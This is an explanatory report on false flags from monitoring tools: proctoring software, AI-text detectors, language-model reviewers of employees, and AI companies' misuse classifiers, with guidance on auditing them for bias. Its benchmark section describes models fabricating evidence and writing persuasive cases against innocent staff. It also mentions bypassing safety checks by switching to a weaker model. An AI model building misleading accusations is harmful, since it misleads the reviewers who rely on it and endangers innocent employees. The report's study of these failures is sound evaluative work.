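Students with darker skin received about five times as many flags as those with lighter skin, and "missing from frame" flags accounted for about four-fifths of the gap. Students with darker skin were also more likely to have a medium or high review priority. Comparing Black and White students gave a similar result, but the other differences between racial groups were not significant.

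Men and women received similar numbers of flags overall, although the software detected men's faces slightly less often. Women with darker skin were the most affected group, with flags 5.6 times as often as women with lighter skin. There were only 24 women with darker skin, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

The researchers also watched the 298 videos still available, to check whether the students' behaviour explained the disparity. They found no significant differences between the groups in signs of cheating, background noise or how often students left the frame or covered their faces. Students with darker skin were somewhat more likely to have light behind or beside them, but the researchers thought this difference too small to explain the gap. The most likely cause is that the software often failed to recognise a face that was in view.

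The review priority was also a poor guide to cheating. The researchers saw possible cheating in 12 videos, none of which showed a Black student, and the software had rated eight of the 12 low priority.

The study did not record disability, and its results don't easily carry over to disabled students, who may face a different problem. If the software misses a face that is in view, the vendor can fix this by improving face detection. But when a student leaves the frame to take medication, the software has detected the event correctly, and the mistake is treating it as suspicious.

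Vendors' accuracy figures may cover only the first problem. Respondus's example of a false positive is a "missing" flag raised when the student's face is clearly visible. The flag for the student taking medication, like Microsoft's "benign true positives", would not count as one. In 2024, the company announced that its false-positive rate had fallen by 80% in a year, according to Baylor University's *Enhanced Flagging for Respondus Monitor*. It also said the improvement let it give flagged events more weight. These changes should help students whose faces the software used to miss, but could make matters worse for students who move out of view because of a disability.

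### The California bar exam

Many flags from California's first remote bar exam, in October 2020, did not lead to a proven violation. The State Bar of California reported that 8,920 people took the exam online using ExamSoft. The other figures come from ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*.

| Stage | People | Share of online examinees |
|---|---|---|
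| Took the exam online | 8,920 | 100% |
| Flagged for review | 3,190 | 36% |
| Sent a violation notice | 432 | 4.8% |
| Violation upheld by 8 January 2021 | 47 | 0.5% |

About 1.5% of the flags had led to an upheld violation, and another six cases were still pending. If everyone else was innocent, the false-positive rate was about 35%. Some of the others may have cheated without leaving the clear and convincing evidence that the bar required. But even if ten times as many people had cheated as the bar could prove, most flags would still have been false.

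The notices described behaviour that could easily be innocent. EFF quotes one notice about the examinee's eyes being out of view "for a prolonged period of time" and another about a recording with no audible sound. Many users of Lenovo laptops were apparently flagged because the software couldn't access their microphones. Reginald Dulaney received a notice for using an electronic device after his laptop crashed during the first essay and he phoned for technical help, according to ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review*.

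These notices affected even people whom the bar later cleared. Recipients had ten days to respond, and EFF said they could not see the video before responding. Possible penalties ranged from a warning to a score of zero, and appealing delayed their results.

Other states took action much less often. New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 remote examinees, or 0.25%. California sent notices at about 19 times that rate. The founder of another exam-software company suggested that some states may have ignored behaviour such as glancing away from the screen while others pursued it. The published figures show that false flags were common, but they are not broken down by disability, so they do not show whether disabled examinees received more of them.

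### A test with students told to cheat

Bergmans and colleagues tested Proctorio at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. They recruited 30 computer science students and asked six to cheat, five to take the test honestly while acting nervous, and 19 to behave as usual. The students acting nervous moved, looked around or muttered more than they normally would. Six staff members then reviewed the recordings without knowing which students had been told to cheat.

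With its default settings, Proctorio gave none of the 30 students a high suspicion score, so it missed all six cheaters but did not wrongly flag the nervous students. The reviewers caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students.

Only five students acted nervous, so their result is weak evidence against the idea that restless behaviour always leads to a high score. If the software gave a high score to 45% of such students, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that none of the five would get one. Acting nervous for a test with nothing at stake may also be very different from having tics or stimming in a real exam. The reviewers did notice that some students were flagged many times for looking away because they were restless or working on paper.

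Many universities would review recordings even without a high score. Eindhoven University of Technology advised always checking the 20% of students with the highest suspicion levels. In the Twente test, that group contained only one cheater under the default settings. Like the alert budgets described earlier, such a quota selects the most unusual students even if nobody has cheated.

### Who reviews the flags

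Vendors argue that a flag only prompts someone to look at the recording. Respondus tells instructors that "flags aren't cheating", and Proctorio's *Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide* says the software follows the administrator's settings and makes no judgement about misconduct. Review can remove many false flags. In the remote exam in *Remote versus on-site proctored exam*, the software flagged 22 candidates as suspicious, while human proctors flagged only two. The software also recorded a noise event for all 472 candidates, so a single event can mean little.

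However, the vendor understates its own role. It decides what the software can measure and supplies the default settings. Temple University advises instructors not to customise the settings until they understand them, and many are therefore likely to accept the vendor's recommendations.

Reviewers may also never look at the recording. In May 2021, ProctorU (2021) stopped selling proctoring that relied only on AI, saying that institutions did not review sessions consistently, that the software created more opportunities to implicate students unfairly, and that it added to instructors' work. The company found that schools and testing authorities reviewed only about 11% of the sessions its AI had flagged. An audit at the University of Iowa put the figure at 14%. ProctorU estimated that reviewing a one-hour exam for 150 students could take nine hours.

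ProctorU had a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells human proctoring, but it was also admitting weaknesses in a product it had been selling. Its example was a student flagged for repeatedly rubbing their eyes, which a trained person would recognise as harmless.

An unreviewed flag can do a lot of harm if the instructor treats it as proof, but none if the instructor ignores it. The figures from ProctorU and Iowa don't show how often each happens. EFF argues that companies should publish how many recordings people review and how many flags they dismiss.

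When people do review recordings, the software often determines where they look. At Twente, reviewers watched the whole recording only if the suspicion score was above 30%. They found this so boring that they all began clicking on the highlighted incidents instead. A reviewer who sees only the moments when a student moved or looked away may not realise that the student does this throughout the exam, including while answering easy questions. As in workplace interviews, reviewers may also mistake an autistic person's manner for dishonesty. ProctorU told US senators that its proctors could distinguish behaviour related to disabilities from cheating, but EFF notes that the company did not explain how it trained them.

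### What students with accommodations report

*Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman et al., 2025) reports interviews with 16 US students who had official exam accommodations and had recently taken a proctored exam online. Their accounts help explain how false flags arise. One student used a screen magnifier and leaned towards the screen to read. A live proctor flagged her so often that she reached the maximum number of flags and her exam ended halfway through. She retook it with a more lenient proctor, who flagged her less, so the result depended on the proctor as well as on her behaviour.

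Another student said the system had flagged him for stimming and moving out of the frame. A student with ADHD said that trying to sit still and look straight ahead made her more anxious, which made it harder to keep still. Monitoring can therefore increase the behaviour it flags. Seven students said monitoring affected their concentration, and the student with the magnifier tried to finish quickly so that her instructor would have fewer flags to review. A student with extra time who did the same would give up part of that adjustment.

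Interviews like these can show that a rule conflicts with a real accommodation and how students respond, but not how often such conflicts happen or whether disabled students receive more flags than others. The student with the magnifier said she had more flags than classmates she had spoken to, but the researchers did not have the proctoring records to check. The study also had no comparison group of students without accommodations, and Kwapisz and colleagues say their findings can't be generalised.

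Other students share some of this anxiety. For *Out of my control* (2023), Pokorny, Ballen and colleagues surveyed students in 11 undergraduate science courses and received 375 usable responses. Students' main concerns included technical problems, harm to their mental health and wrongful accusations of cheating. A student's fear of being wrongly flagged is therefore not evidence that they belong to a group the software flags more often.

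### Remote exams and access

Remote exams can also help disabled students. *Supporting Every Learner*, from the proctoring vendor Proctortrack, points out that remote exams allow extra time and flexible scheduling around chronic illness or medication. A student at home may also be able to use familiar equipment and avoid a noisy exam hall.

Some indirect evidence supports this argument. DeLacey reports in *Remote learning during pandemic aids medical students with disabilities* that the number of US medical students who reported a disability rose by more than 25% during the pandemic, yet requests for adjustments such as extra time or a quieter room fell. Students may have needed fewer adjustments at home, but the fall could have other causes. The evidence also concerns remote learning in general, so it doesn't show that automated proctoring helped.

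The benefits come mainly from where and when students take the exam, not from flagging their movements, so a university can keep many of these benefits while changing the monitoring. In its guidance, the University of Wisconsin–Madison includes a way to bypass proctoring for individual students and asks instructors to record each agreed adjustment by email. One student in the interviews arranged through the disability office to take exams without video monitoring. Bergmans and colleagues suggest having a person watch a small group live without recording them, although a live proctor can also misapply the rules, as happened in Bergan's case.

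### How detectors judge AI-written text

Some instructors also run students' essays through software that estimates whether AI wrote them. The software usually compares an essay with general patterns in human and AI writing (a population comparison), not with the student's earlier work.

Two features that people often associate with AI-written text are low perplexity and low burstiness. Perplexity measures how hard a language model finds it to predict each word:

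perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. If it gave every word a one-in-20 chance, the perplexity is 20. Burstiness here measures how much sentence length varies. One version divides the standard deviation of sentence lengths by their mean, so a text whose sentences are all the same length scores zero. A person's writing could therefore look machine-generated if its style is plain and regular.

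People writing in a second language may be especially likely to be wrongly flagged. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classed 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The average rate fell to 11.6% after the researchers altered the essays with AI, the kind of help the detectors were meant to catch.

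Those results date from 2023, and some newer detectors make far fewer errors in tests. Turnitin, which sells a detector, responded that its product showed a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

### Autistic writing

In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested whether a detector was more likely to flag autistic writers than other writers. They collected posts from 13 Reddit forums for autistic people and 12 general forums where people also wrote long personal accounts. They used at most one post per author, removed posts that appeared to be about autistic relatives, and excluded anyone from the general group who had also posted in the autism group.

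They then ran every post through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from its GPT-2 model. The detector estimates the probability that a text is AI-generated, and the researchers counted a post as flagged if that probability was above 50%. Posts in the autism group tended to be shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so the researchers cut every post to exactly 300 words in the second experiment. The table shows the results of both experiments, with confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

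| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 59,947 | 33,216 |
| Length | At least 1,000 characters | 300 words |
| Flagged in the autism group | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Flagged in the general group | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Adjusted odds ratio | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.09 to 1.42 | 1.24 to 1.81 |

An odds ratio of 1.50 means that the odds of a flag were 50% higher in the autism group, after adjustment for features such as perplexity and the date of the post. The absolute difference was small, about five extra flags per 1,000 posts, but it can add up over many assignments. If the second experiment's rates applied to essays and each error were independent, a student in the autism group who submitted 40 essays would have a 50% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 38% for a student in the general group. In practice, the errors would probably fall mostly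 on students whose style the detector misclassifies, so fewer students would be falsely flagged, but each would be flagged more often.

Perplexity and burstiness were about the same in both groups, or slightly higher in the autism group, so the usual explanation, that autistic people write more predictably, did not fit the data. The detector must have responded to something else, which the experiments did not identify.

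The difference may come from the subject matter. The autism group wrote mostly about autism and the general group about other things, and the researchers acknowledge that they could have matched the topics more closely. They also suspect that the true difference is larger than the one they measured, because each group probably contained some people who belonged in the other. Such mixing would tend to hide a real difference, but topic could still account for some or all of the one they found.

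The experiments also covered only one old detector and informal posts, not essays. Some posts written after 2020 may really have been AI-generated, and the researchers had no way of knowing which. They briefly tried a second free detector, but it gave identical scores, which suggests it was running the same model. The study is good evidence that this detector treated the two groups of posts differently, but much weaker evidence about how current products treat autistic students' essays.

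A flagged essay is harder to review than a flagged exam because an AI detector gives only a score. A proctoring flag comes with a video, and a plagiarism report can point to the copied source. Schnell points out that even the score is unclear. "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that AI wrote the essay or the share of the text that looks like AI. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, Turnitin's vice-president of AI says that a result should start a conversation between teacher and student. The vice-president also says that the company reports no score below 20% and tests to keep false positives under 1%.

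A teacher can make that conversation more useful by asking for drafts and comparing the essay with the student's earlier work. The comparison should help a student whose style has always been formal or repetitive, but not a first-year student with no earlier essays to show.

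## AI oversight tools that watch people

AI oversight tools watch people in two main ways. Some use a language model to read records of what employees do, work out what is normal for each of them and write the case for suspecting someone. Others let AI companies and employers monitor how people use AI systems, to catch misuse such as hacking or to restrict what children can see. Personal baselines matter mostly for the first kind. Nobody appears to have published false-positive rates among neurodivergent people for either kind.

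### Language models as reviewers of staff

Ciocarlie and colleagues say that AI agents that model each employee's behaviour could solve two practical problems. Analysts have to keep adjusting the baselines as people's habits shift, and during a theft nobody can review every flagged event fast enough. The researchers also expect agents to judge similar cases consistently, because agents don't get tired.

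An AI agent's consistency would help an employee whose case might otherwise reach an exhausted analyst. But if the agent misreads blunt writing as hostile, it could do so for every blunt writer at every company that installs a copy. And if an employer lets the agent act because people are too slow, the agent may lock an innocent person's account before anyone checks.

Newcomers could also face extra scrutiny. Ciocarlie and colleagues suggest that agents could research new contributors to open-source software and keep examining their code for anomalous behaviour. Their paper is a proposal without test results, and they acknowledge that people would need to verify the agents' output.

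### The OrgForge-IT benchmark

In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested language models on this kind of work using 51 days of logins, chat messages, emails and file activity from a simulated company. In the main test, ten models, all available by March 2026, had to find two employees: Tasha, who is disgruntled, and Jax, who steals data.

Each model worked in three stages. It first read records from before any wrongdoing and named anyone who looked statistically anomalous. It then read later records a week at a time and escalated people who showed at least two warning signs. Finally, it received each escalated person's full timeline and messages and wrote a verdict of innocent, suspicious or likely threat, with evidence and a recommended action.

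The warning signs include "unusual hours access" and "sentiment drift". Unusual hours access can be a harmless chat message sent at a suspicious time, or a login between 7 and 9 p.m. from the employee's usual device. Sentiment drift is a change of tone. Tasha's messages become passive-aggressive and Jax's become deliberately neutral, so either a sour tone or a flat one can count as a sign of guilt.

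| Model | Innocent staff flagged at the first stage | Real threats found | Innocent people in final verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Devstral 2 | 2.1% | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| Six others, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v3.2 | 2.1% to 2.3% | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.3% | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.3% | 2 of 2 | 1 |

A rate of 2.1% is one person out of 48, and 81.3% is 39 people. In a company of 10,000, the lower rate would mean about 208 innocent people flagged at the first stage. But a single case among 48 people is too few for a reliable estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 11%.

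The final stage removed most of the errors. Llama 3.3 escalated 41 people, only two of whom were real threats, then cleared 38 of the 41 after reading their full records. This is some evidence that a language model can correct its initial mistakes when given more context.

The benchmark doesn't appear to include any innocent employees with unusual habits. Its normal employees log in one to three times a day, starting in the morning, from a known device on the company network. Flynt describes no innocent person who regularly works at night or has always written bluntly. No model wrongly cited unusual hours as evidence against an innocent person, but the models had little chance to make that mistake if only the guilty kept unusual hours.

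No model escalated Tasha or Jax before their behaviour changed. Flynt concludes that the models were detecting changes, not fixed characteristics. But both employees had behaved normally until then, so the test doesn't show how the models would treat someone who had always been unusual.

Tasha's case shows the problem most clearly. She logs in at odd hours, writes passive-aggressive messages and reads other departments' work tickets, but her record contains no sign that she took data out of the company. All ten models gave her an adverse verdict, and the scoring credited them with finding only the odd hours and the change of tone. The innocent employee from the earlier example, who works in the evening to avoid a noisy office, could leave much the same record if they were openly annoyed about the noise. The benchmark rewards models for flagging Tasha but includes no such employee to test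 for false positives.

### Explanations and persuasive stories

Unlike a z-score, a language model can take into account why someone's behaviour changed. When the employee from the earlier example moves from a 9 a.m. start to 11 a.m., the first late login has a z-score of 5 whatever the reason. A language model with access to the manager's email agreeing to the change could dismiss the flag the same day. It could also recognise that a late login, a new browser and a quiet week all come from one change in someone's working arrangements.

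The benchmark includes one innocent person, Chris, whose record contains a good explanation for a suspicious login. Jax, a colleague, phones Chris, and within minutes someone logs in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar computer on a home internet connection. All ten models connected the call with the login, but eight still rated Chris as suspicious or a likely threat.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared Chris by comparing the login with his own history. He normally used a phone and approved logins by push notification or text message, and his normal work continued on his usual devices that day. A simple anomaly score would have counted the unfamiliar login against him, but the two models treated it as evidence that somebody else had used his account.

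Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that all of Chris's other logins that day came from his known device on the company network, and DeepSeek labelled him a victim of social engineering, but both still returned a verdict of suspicious. Opus did better than the two smaller Claude models, so the more capable models released since March may also do better, but the benchmark has only one case of this kind.

A language model can also make weak evidence look strong. An analyst who sees a z-score of 3.2 knows it measures only how unusual something is. A written verdict with citations, a confidence level and a recommended action looks more like the result of an investigation. Two models, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, cited snooping in other departments' tickets where the answer key recorded none. When Flynt removed the fixed list of behaviours from the instructions, Opus described Jax's conduct in eleven narrative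 phrases of its own. Those descriptions were broadly accurate, but Jax really was a thief. A model could write just as fluently about an innocent person and present their evening logins as an attempt to avoid colleagues.

Nobody appears to have tested whether analysts are more likely to believe a mistaken flag when a language model has written the argument for it. An employer could reduce the risk by requiring the model to also give the best innocent explanation and name the records that would confirm it. The reviewer would need to check those records, because a dishonest employee could write a false explanation into a calendar or chat message.

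### Judgements about autistic and disabled people

Some innocent explanations reveal a diagnosis, and language models may treat people differently when told about it. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) analysed 345,000 responses from six models to compare the advice given when users did and did not mention being autistic. They based the scenarios, such as deciding whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day, on 12 stereotypes about autism.

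Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The largest change was in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which advised declining social invitations 74.4% of the time when the user disclosed autism and 15.5% when they didn't. Across the models, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. Some of the 11 autistic adults interviewed found such advice supportive, while others found it infantilising. One objected that it "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody".

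The experiment tested how disclosure affected advice, not whether it made users seem suspicious. Even the honesty scenarios, where disclosure had little effect, asked only whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth. A reviewer who shared the assumptions behind the advice might excuse an autistic employee for withdrawing from colleagues, but find it strange if that employee became more sociable.

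Hiring is closer to workplace review than advice is, because the model judges the person. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, asked models to choose between job candidates with identical qualifications and backgrounds. The models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to say. If a model that reviews staff behaved the same way, either disclosing a disability or leaving the question blank could harm an employee.

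Other studies find mistaken or stereotyped ideas about autism in language models. Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, simulated group tasks with autistic and non-autistic characters and found that ChatGPT assumed autistic people were socially dependent. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, report that language models perpetuate myths about autism more than people do. The text detector that Chambers and Kelley tested flagged posts from autism forums slightly more often than others, but it was classifying authorship, not conduct.

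These results are a good reason to test language-model reviewers for bias, but they don't establish that such reviewers are more suspicious of neurodivergent employees. The models Wohn and colleagues tested are also several generations old. As with human reviewers, an employer can avoid much of the risk by giving the model the practical explanation but not the diagnosis.

### How AI companies monitor requests

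AI companies monitor for misuse mainly by examining the content of conversations. Anthropic uses versions of its Claude model as classifiers, each meant to detect a specific kind of policy violation, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). These classifiers compare content with a fixed standard, so a user who keeps odd hours or has an unusual writing style should not trigger one unless the content itself resembles a violation.

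OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, also considers users' recent activity. It says that the content of a single request to its GPT-5.6 models can trigger an extra safety check, and so can a high volume of recent requests about cybersecurity or biology that its systems consider risky. In the second case, the checks may temporarily apply to every request on the account, whatever its subject. Activity in Codex can affect the same person's use of ChatGPT, and new risky requests can prolong the checks. The user can retry with a weaker model that doesn't have these checks. Reporting a mistake with the thumbs-down button doesn't immediately lift the checks.

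The earlier system was stricter. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a developer's guide based partly on OpenAI's documentation, Codex automatically sent suspicious requests to the weaker GPT-5.2 and could redirect all of a user's requests after repeated flags. Vaughan lists complaints from developers, including one who was flagged during routine work on a user interface. These complaints suggest that false positives occurred, but they don't show how often.

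Some restrictions also affect people whose activity wasn't flagged. Companies can build OpenAI's models into their own software, and according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity above a threshold can lead to a temporary loss of access. If the company hasn't given each user a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access, so one security engineer's legitimate tests could interrupt the work of colleagues who had never asked about security. If users have identifiers, OpenAI may restrict only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate research, and people can appeal if they need access back before the seven-day restriction ends.

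None of these documents describes comparing users with their own normal behaviour. A security researcher who sends the same kind of risky-looking request every day can keep triggering OpenAI's account-level checks, but would soon look normal against a personal baseline. The same could happen to a student with an intense interest in computer viruses. OpenAI has a good reason not to use a personal baseline, because a criminal who asked for hacking help every day would also look normal.

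OpenAI's main remedy is a programme that interrupts approved security professionals less often. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone repairing it or someone planning an attack, so the programme relies on evidence about the person's identity. This should help researchers with recognised employers, but self-taught researchers and newcomers may find it harder to get approval.

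Automated systems may also respond to how people connect to a service. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Possible False Positive Detection During a Codex Development Workflow*, a developer blames their account's suspension on working remotely from several devices. That may be the cause, but the post doesn't establish it.

### Age prediction

ChatGPT's age prediction makes more use of people's behaviour. It looks at the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use their account and how long the account has existed, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If the system predicts that a user is under 18, it moves them into ChatGPT for Teens, even if they gave an adult's date of birth when they signed up. This version restricts content such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay. It also reminds users more often to take a break, according to Constantin's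 *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

The system apparently compares an account's history with patterns typical of teenagers and adults. It is not meant to find departures from that history, so an adult who has kept unusual hours for years gets no clear protection from being consistent. Some neurodivergent adults might have hours or interests that the system associates with teenagers, but OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether this happens.

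New users may be at a disadvantage as well. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the company defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information. This is a reasonable way to protect children, but the company is more likely to be unsure about an adult with a short history.

OpenAI gives no error rate in either document. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often it mistakes adults for minors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors and the system correctly identifies 88 of them. If it also restricts 1% of the adults, they make up 9% of the restricted accounts. If it restricts 5%, they make up 34%. Adult subscribers have complained of being put in the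 teen version, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, but complaints can't establish whether the actual rate is closer to 1% or 5%.

Adults whom OpenAI's age prediction mistakes for minors can correct the error by giving a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Once Persona confirms their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so the same unusual habits can't trigger the restriction again. Workplace monitoring rarely offers such a lasting correction, because proof that someone was innocent last month doesn't show that they are innocent now. Misjudged adults still have to give up some privacy to get the service that other adults receive automatically.

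### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many of those bans it reverses on appeal. The figures come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), a later Anthropic report and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
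| Bans overturned | About 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 5.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3% | 3% | 11% |

The success rate more than tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned more accounts for reasons that were easy to disprove. We can't tell from the totals which of these explains the increase.

Anthropic's appeal figures do not give a false-positive rate, or even show what share of the bans were wrong, because about 96% of banned accounts did not appeal in the first half of 2026. If every reversal corrected a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in that period. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, the total would be about 1.2 million. The second figure may well be too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason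 to appeal. But some innocent people do not appeal either, and reviewers may reject valid appeals.

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists several grounds for a ban, including repeated policy violations, other breaches of the company's terms and opening an account in an unsupported location. Not every ban therefore results from a classifier that reads conversations. The published totals combine these grounds, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 42,000 reversals corrected a misjudgement of what someone wrote.

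## How to audit a monitoring tool for this effect

Outsiders have to guess at errors from published totals, but an employer that runs a monitoring tool has most of the records needed to measure whether it flags some innocent people more often than others. An audit has six steps:

1. Decide which outcome to count, such as a flag, an investigation or a sanction.
2. Choose the groups to compare.
3. Obtain the data.
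4. Compare the groups, allowing for chance.
5. Find the cause of any difference.
6. Change the tool and test it again.

Getting the data is usually the hardest part, because employers rarely know who is neurodivergent. But they can first learn a lot from ordinary personnel records.

### Which outcome to count

Flags, investigations and sanctions can each be unequal for different reasons. If software flags night workers at the same rate as everyone else, but analysts investigate their flags twice as often, changing the software won't help. The Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit therefore examined each stage of the student-grant checks separately, including the risk profile, the manual selection of students and their later objections. An employer can calculate, for each group, the share of people flagged, the share of those flagged who are investigated and the share of those investigated who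 are sanctioned.

As noted earlier, the employer can compare flag rates in place of false-positive rates when wrongdoing is rare. The two are related as follows:

flag rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose 0.05% of employees steal data and the tool catches 90% of them. If the false-positive rate is 1% in one group and 3% in another, the flag rates are 1.04% and 3.04%. The ratio of flag rates is 2.9, which is close enough to the false-positive ratio of 3 for an audit. This approximation only works when wrongdoing is rare compared with false positives. At the same theft rate, if the tool flagged only 0.01% of innocent people, more than four-fifths of its flags would point to thieves, and a difference in flag rates could reflect a difference in theft.

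Another advantage of flag rates is that they cover everyone. For this reason, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues compared students' risk classifications in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. They had records of 298,882 students, but knew whether the grant was justified for only the 3,179 whose cases staff had reviewed.

Statisticians call this problem selective labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can misrepresent how well a system works. An employer that investigates only flagged people can calculate the tool's precision, but it can't tell how many thieves the tool missed. It may also draw the wrong conclusion about who steals. Suppose thieves are equally common in two groups of the same size, but the tool catches 30% of them in one group and 10% in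 the other. The first group will have three times as many recorded thefts, which could seem to justify flagging it more often.

Auditors can find out what the tool misses by planting simulated thefts in test data. This is more practical than checking a random sample of unflagged people. Random checks helped in the Swedish benefits case, but if five in 10,000 employees are thieves, a sample of 500 would most likely contain none.

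### When fairness measures disagree

The auditor should choose the main measure before seeing the results, because different measures can lead to different conclusions about the same system. *fairmetrics* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which hospital patients with respiratory failure will die within 28 days.

| Measure | Women | Men | Statistically significant difference? |
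|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 8% | 3% | Yes |
| Share of deaths missed | 38% | 62% | Yes |
| Precision | 62% | 66% | No |
| Accuracy | 87% | 88% | No |

An auditor who checked only precision or accuracy would find no significant difference between men and women. The model appears to treat women worse when the auditor compares false-positive rates, but men worse when the auditor compares missed deaths. The false-positive rate is the right main measure of the burden on innocent employees, with the detection rate reported beside it to show any loss of security.

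*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) reports that fairness metrics conflict severely in face recognition, but the evidence is weak. The paper groups people by the first letter of their names, and its disagreement index appears to treat high accuracy and low error as conflicting results. In its table of results for four groups, accuracy and both error rates rank the groups in the same order. The published formula gives those figures a disagreement score of about 0.9, but the score falls to 0.02 if the accuracy scale is reversed so that a higher number is worse on every measure.

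### Groups that need no sensitive data

An employer can start with differences in length of service, working pattern and recent changes. These differences should also matter most if the earlier calculations are right.

| Group | Source of the data | What to check if the tool over-flags them |
|---|---|---|
| In their first 30 days | Start dates | Thin histories and first-time flags |
| Back from at least 30 days' absence | Leave dates, without the reason | Baseline windows that emptied during the absence |
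| Changed role or hours in the past 60 days | Personnel records | Baselines that describe the old routine |
| Night and part-time workers | Contracts or login times | Peer and population comparison |
| The most variable fifth of staff | Earlier activity logs | A spread borrowed from everyone |

The auditor should measure variability in one period and count flags in the next. If both came from the same period, a single extreme day could put someone in the variable group and also cause their flag, so variability and flags would appear linked even if the tool was fair.

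Groups can also differ in their jobs. If most new hires work in software development and developers get many flags, newcomers will look over-flagged even if length of service makes no difference. The auditor can compare people within the same role, or each newcomer's first month with their seventh. Counting flags per 1,000 working days adjusts for part-time staff having fewer days on which the tool could flag them.

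These comparisons can reveal several of the likely causes of unfair flags without anyone disclosing a diagnosis. They will miss people whose difference doesn't show up in their hours, tenure or activity counts, such as someone who has visible tics on a webcam or writes bluntly.

### Whether a few people receive most of the flags

An employer can also check whether errors are concentrated in a few people, without defining any groups. *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* (2018) shows that a low average can hide this. In its test of typing recognition with 736 people, the average error rate was about 1%, but three people had rates above 10%.

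*Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* proposes measuring how unevenly errors fall across people with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if everyone has the same number of errors and approaches 1 if one person has them all. *SoK* (2025) applies it to a system that recognises people by how their hands disturb a Wi-Fi signal, and argues that the methods with the best average accuracy can concentrate errors on a minority. Its figures support this better for wrongly accepted impostors than for wrongly rejected genuine users, and wrongful rejection is the error closer to a false flag. The coefficients for wrongful rejections ranged from 0.35 to 0.46 across six methods, with no clear relation to accuracy, and the test covered only about 20 people.

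When flags are rare, the Gini coefficient is high even if they fall at random, because most people have none. For example, if a company of 1,000 people has 200 flags in a year, at least 800 people have none. The auditor therefore has to compare the measured coefficient with the one expected from random flagging.

| Flags in the year | People expected by chance | People in an invented company |
|---|---|---|
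| None | 819 | 920 |
| One | 164 | 50 |
| Two | 16 | 15 |
| Three or more | 1 | 15, with eight flags each |
| **Gini coefficient** | 0.83 | 0.96 |

In the invented company, 15 people receive 60% of the flags. The coefficient rises from 0.83 to 0.96, which looks modest on its own, so the number of people with repeated flags is easier to interpret. The auditor can then look at what those 15 have in common. They might share a job, use the same screen reader or work at night, or some might be stealing.

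This method works well when a tool repeatedly makes the same mistake about someone. It is poor at finding a small excess of flags spread across a large group, such as one extra a year for one in every 50 neurodivergent employees.

### Asking people to identify themselves

To measure the effect on neurodivergent people directly, an employer needs to know who they are, and it can ask only where the law allows. Data from existing disability forms may be too broad. Kamruzzaman and Kim quote a definition used in job listings from large technology companies that puts autism, ADHD and dyslexia in the same yes-or-no question as paralysis and asthma, so an auditor could learn little from a "yes" about anyone's working habits.

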